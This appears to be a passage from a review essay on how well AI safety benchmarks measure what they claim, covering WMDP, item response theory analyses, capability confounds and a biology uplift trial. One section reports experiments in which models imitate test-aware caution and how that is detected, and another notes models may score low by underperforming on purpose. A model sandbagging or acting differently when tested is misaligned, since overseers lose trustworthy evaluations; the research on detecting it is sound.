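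Developers describe WMDP in ways that point to different cognitive levels. Amazon's *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) treats it as a measure of "hazardous-knowledge recall", which is Remember. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the same questions as tests of conceptual knowledge and understanding. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the subjects of the 408 chemistry questions, from general knowledge to purification and analysis, but the subjects alone don't establish the level. Two annotators with a rubric could classify the questions in a few weeks.

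Information on who wrote the items is also incomplete. AIR-Bench 2024 contains 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. Most are machine-written prompts that people reviewed, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), which gives no exact share. People wrote the 1,000 hostile dialogues in Anthropic Red Team, another common benchmark.

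Experts wrote the rubrics for the propensity battery by Romero and colleagues, and GPT-4o wrote all 8,376 items. The items cover 28 propensities, including risk aversion, agreeableness and need for power. Each item's label gives the range of propensity levels at which the intended answer is correct. GPT-5.1 rated the items without seeing these labels. Its range matched the label exactly for 30.5% of the items, and both ends of its range were within one level of the label's for 83.2%.

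The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the battery uses only six ranges, in equal numbers: −3 to 0, −3 to 1, −3 to 2, −2 to 3, −1 to 3 and 0 to 3. A rater who always answered "−2 to 2" without reading the items would be within one level at both ends for four of the six ranges, or 67% of the items. Like the machine-written exam questions that missed their intended cognitive level, these items need to be checked by people before anyone relies on their labels.

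### What the answers of many models reveal

Even without labels, researchers can look for structure in models' answers. If two benchmarks rank models in the same order, they probably measure much the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 items and 192 models.

They first removed items that no model answered or that every model answered alike, which left 5,067 items. For each benchmark, they fitted an item response theory (IRT) model with difficulty and discrimination parameters, treating the response the benchmark rewards as the correct one. This gave each model eight ability scores, one per benchmark. They then looked for a smaller number of factors underlying these scores, using the 134 models with a valid score on every item.

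One factor explained 47% of the variation in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three.

| Benchmark | Intended to test | Items | How answers are scored | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 296 | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | 438 | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
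| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | 676 | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | 1,318 | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Telling the truth | 817 | Automatic text-similarity score | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | 802 | Trained classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | 520 | Search for fixed phrases | Contextual harm |
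| Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context | 200 | Search for fixed phrases | Contextual harm |

The first factor is the most convincing. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, and both correlate negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77). Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. If models differed mainly in how well they tell the two apart, the better ones would do well on all three benchmarks.

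This makes an average safety score hard to interpret. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 40% of harmless ones, while another refuses 75% and answers 90%. On two tests of refusal and one of over-refusal, the second model has the higher average, 80 to 77. With two more tests of refusal, which measure nothing new, the first model leads by 84 to 78.

The other two factors are less certain because only two benchmarks define each. Do-Not-Answer is a refusal test, so its grouping with truthfulness is odd. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by searching for fixed phrases, so "contextual harm" may partly reflect the scoring method. Scoring AdvBench's answers with a language model would test this. If the scoring method matters, AdvBench should then move closer to the other refusal tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries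 that need validation, and acknowledge that they can't clearly tell from their data whether there are two factors or three.

Few items are needed to reproduce the results. Three tests of 25 items each, less than 2% of the total, estimate the three factors for models that were not used to choose the items. Their rankings of those models correlate with the full benchmarks' rankings at 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Redundancy in the benchmarks explains part of this agreement, since random sets of 25 items reach 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87. Another method, which picks each item based on the model's earlier answers, uses about ten items to reproduce the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. This reduces the cost of running those tests by 97% to 99%.

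Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) report similar savings on six benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference. Six items were enough to approximate the ranking on AIR-Bench 2024. But on SafetyBench, adaptive selection hadn't reached the target after 3,000 items, while a random sample reached it with about 556. The researchers also warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models are tested.

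Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that benchmarks often have thousands of questions and few models, whereas human exams have few questions and thousands of examinees. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their models into two halves. The 25 AdvBench items that seemed to discriminate best between models in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised the figure to 68%.

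A short test that reproduces a long test's results has the same weaknesses, and the match doesn't show that either test predicts how a model behaves in use. A model might recognise a test and act more cautiously than usual. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by instructing models to be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on some. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, they detected 90% to 97% of the runs with selective caution, because the models failed easy items while passing harder ones. They detected only 35% of the runs with caution on every item, which look like those of an ordinary strict model. Comparing a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate detected 84% of these runs. A model trained to hide its behaviour would probably be harder to detect than one following a prompt.

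### When reasoning ability moves a safety score

The eight benchmarks included no tests of general ability, so the study couldn't show whether any safety score also depends on it. Ai2's BenchMIRT applies multidimensional IRT to the answers of 100 openly available models on more than 34,000 questions, drawn from six benchmarks of general reasoning as well as ten of safety. The analysis wasn't given these two categories, but the two main dimensions it found match them.

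The table shows how strongly scores on some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension. For safety, a positive number means that safer models score higher. Ai2 reports these figures with the opposite sign, but the direction of such a dimension is arbitrary.

| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge exams | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| WildJailbreak | Resisting attempts to get round the rules | 0.14 | 0.90 |
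| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic language | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ and WMDP measure general reasoning far more than safety. Better reasoning makes a model look safer on BBQ and more dangerous on WMDP. One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride. A model has to keep track of who did what and answer from the evidence, so one that confuses the two people gets a low score even if it has no prejudice about age.

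A model's capability can change its safety score even when its conduct stays the same. Suppose two models never rely on stereotypes when they answer three-option questions about a story, and guess at random when they don't understand it. If one understands the story in 70% of the questions and the other in 95%, they score 80% and 97%, so the more capable model looks much less biased. Capability has the opposite effect on a hazard-knowledge test, where a correct answer counts as unsafe. If one model knows 40% of the answers to a four-option test and another knows 80%, and both guess the rest, they get 55% and 85% right. Their safety scores are then 45% and 15%, although their conduct was the same, since both answered every question.

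Reasoning can also matter more for some items in a benchmark than for others. Ai2 found that scores on the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak track general reasoning more than scores on the harmful ones do, as do scores on HarmBench's copyright items, such as a request for the lyrics of a famous song. The copyright result may arise because a model that can't remember the lyrics can't break copyright by reciting them. Greater ability could raise or lower scores on disguised requests. A weak model may misunderstand the request and give a useless answer that counts as safe, while a stronger one may understand it and either comply or refuse.

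The negative correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones seems to fit badly with Ai2's finding that performance on harmless prompts tracks reasoning. Strictness and understanding may both matter, with differences in strictness outweighing differences in understanding among the models in the UK study. HarmBench is the only benchmark the two studies share, so neither closely tests the other's results. Ai2's models also all date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

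A benchmark builder can distinguish failures of understanding from failures of conduct by asking each question in two versions, the original and a neutral one. The neutral version of the question about the ride would tell the same story about two people of the same age. A model that fails both versions probably can't follow the story, while one that fails only the original probably does so because of the age difference. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead keep every question easy, which takes less work but leaves out the disguised and complicated requests that a determined person would use.

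### Can recall questions stand in for danger?

Developers report WMDP scores as evidence about whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* reports that four models scored 78% to 86% on the 1,273 biology questions and 65% to 77% on the chemistry questions. Whether such a score indicates real danger depends on how much of that danger comes from knowing facts.

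The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the largest public randomised trial of its kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone received the goals, safety training and four hours of training in using language models, but no other instructions.

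Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial had only nine successes, so it can't rule out a large effect. The confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter as many successes with models as without them to 2.6 times as many. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

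Other results suggest that models may help somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). People with models got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low success rates, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

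Hong and colleagues discuss two reasons why models can do well on biology benchmarks but help novices so little. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Physical skill also matters, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a sample.

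These reasons go beyond the difference between recall and higher cognitive levels. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their results on tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, which require more than recall. Replacing every Remember question in a hazard test with an Analyze question would therefore not close the gap, because the test would still leave out the person and the laboratory.

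The trial is also a poor guide to the worst case, as its authors stress. The models date from mid-2025, and newer tools specialise in biology. The participants were novices working alone, so the trial does not show what a trained biologist could do with the same models. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that a higher WMDP score doesn't by itself show that a model can make chemical weapons, and that the test doesn't cover multistep tasks or willingness to help. It justifies using the benchmark on the grounds that WMDP is standardised and public, so anyone can repeat the test and compare models. A trial with 153 people takes months and can't be rerun for each new model.

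Comparing a model with those already available is the stronger argument, because it helps show whether a release adds danger even if nobody knows how much danger a given score represents. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* finds that its model scores no higher than similar open models that anyone can already download. The comparison is only useful to the extent that the scores measure what matters, since two models with equal scores could differ in how well they guide a user through a procedure. In Amazon's report on Nova Premier, for example, the model beat Nova Pro by only 2 points on the biology questions and 3 on chemistry, but by more on two benchmarks that focus on procedures.

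Low scores are also more informative than high ones. A model that lacks the basic facts of a field is unlikely to be much help in it unless it can look them up, whereas a model that has them may still be of little use to a novice. But a low score is informative in this way only if it reflects a real lack of knowledge, and a model could also score low by refusing to answer or by underperforming on purpose.

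WMDP scores among Ai2's models have a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning, so about four-fifths of the variation in those scores (r² = 0.79) is associated with differences in general ability. A developer who already knows how capable a model is learns little more from its WMDP score. The benchmark is more useful when developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which is one of its intended uses. WMDP accuracy should then fall while general ability stays the same, and a proxy can show whether that happened.

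### Recommendations from a review of 210 benchmarks

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and compared them with practice in safety engineering. They describe the scores as proxies of proxies. Researchers turn an idea such as "safety" into a set of prompts, then reduce the responses to a number, and each step can lose part of what matters.

| Problem | Evidence | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
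| Narrow coverage | 81% of the benchmarks test only known, predefined risks | State what the benchmark leaves out; search openly for new kinds of failure; treat familiar machine-learning problems, such as unfamiliar data, as safety problems |
| Crude measures of risk | 79% rely mainly on pass or fail rates; 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify them | Relate failure rates to how often such situations arise; base severity on recognised frameworks; report uncertainty and add safety margins |
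| Weak links to the real world | 68% test single exchanges; 38% ground their definitions in an established framework, regulation or social standard | Define each harm and whose values decide it; record exact versions; use data from real conversations; revise the benchmark with the people affected |

Following the advice to relate failure rates to real use can change how models compare. Suppose two chatbots each comply with 5% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, and each handles a million requests a day. If one in 1,000 requests to the first is harmful, it will comply with about 50 harmful requests a day. If the second serves a school and only one in 100,000 is harmful, it will comply with about one every two days.

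None of the ten recommendations mentions cognitive demand, but the one about defining each harm could easily include it. If a builder states that a bias test also requires following a complicated story, readers know how to interpret a low score. To measure the effect, the builder must also publish each model's answer to every item. In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that overall scores can't show whether irrelevant factors drive a result or whether the items still distinguish between models. Their example is RealToxicityPrompts, a test of toxic language that could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT by 2023, though safety researchers still used it widely after 2024.
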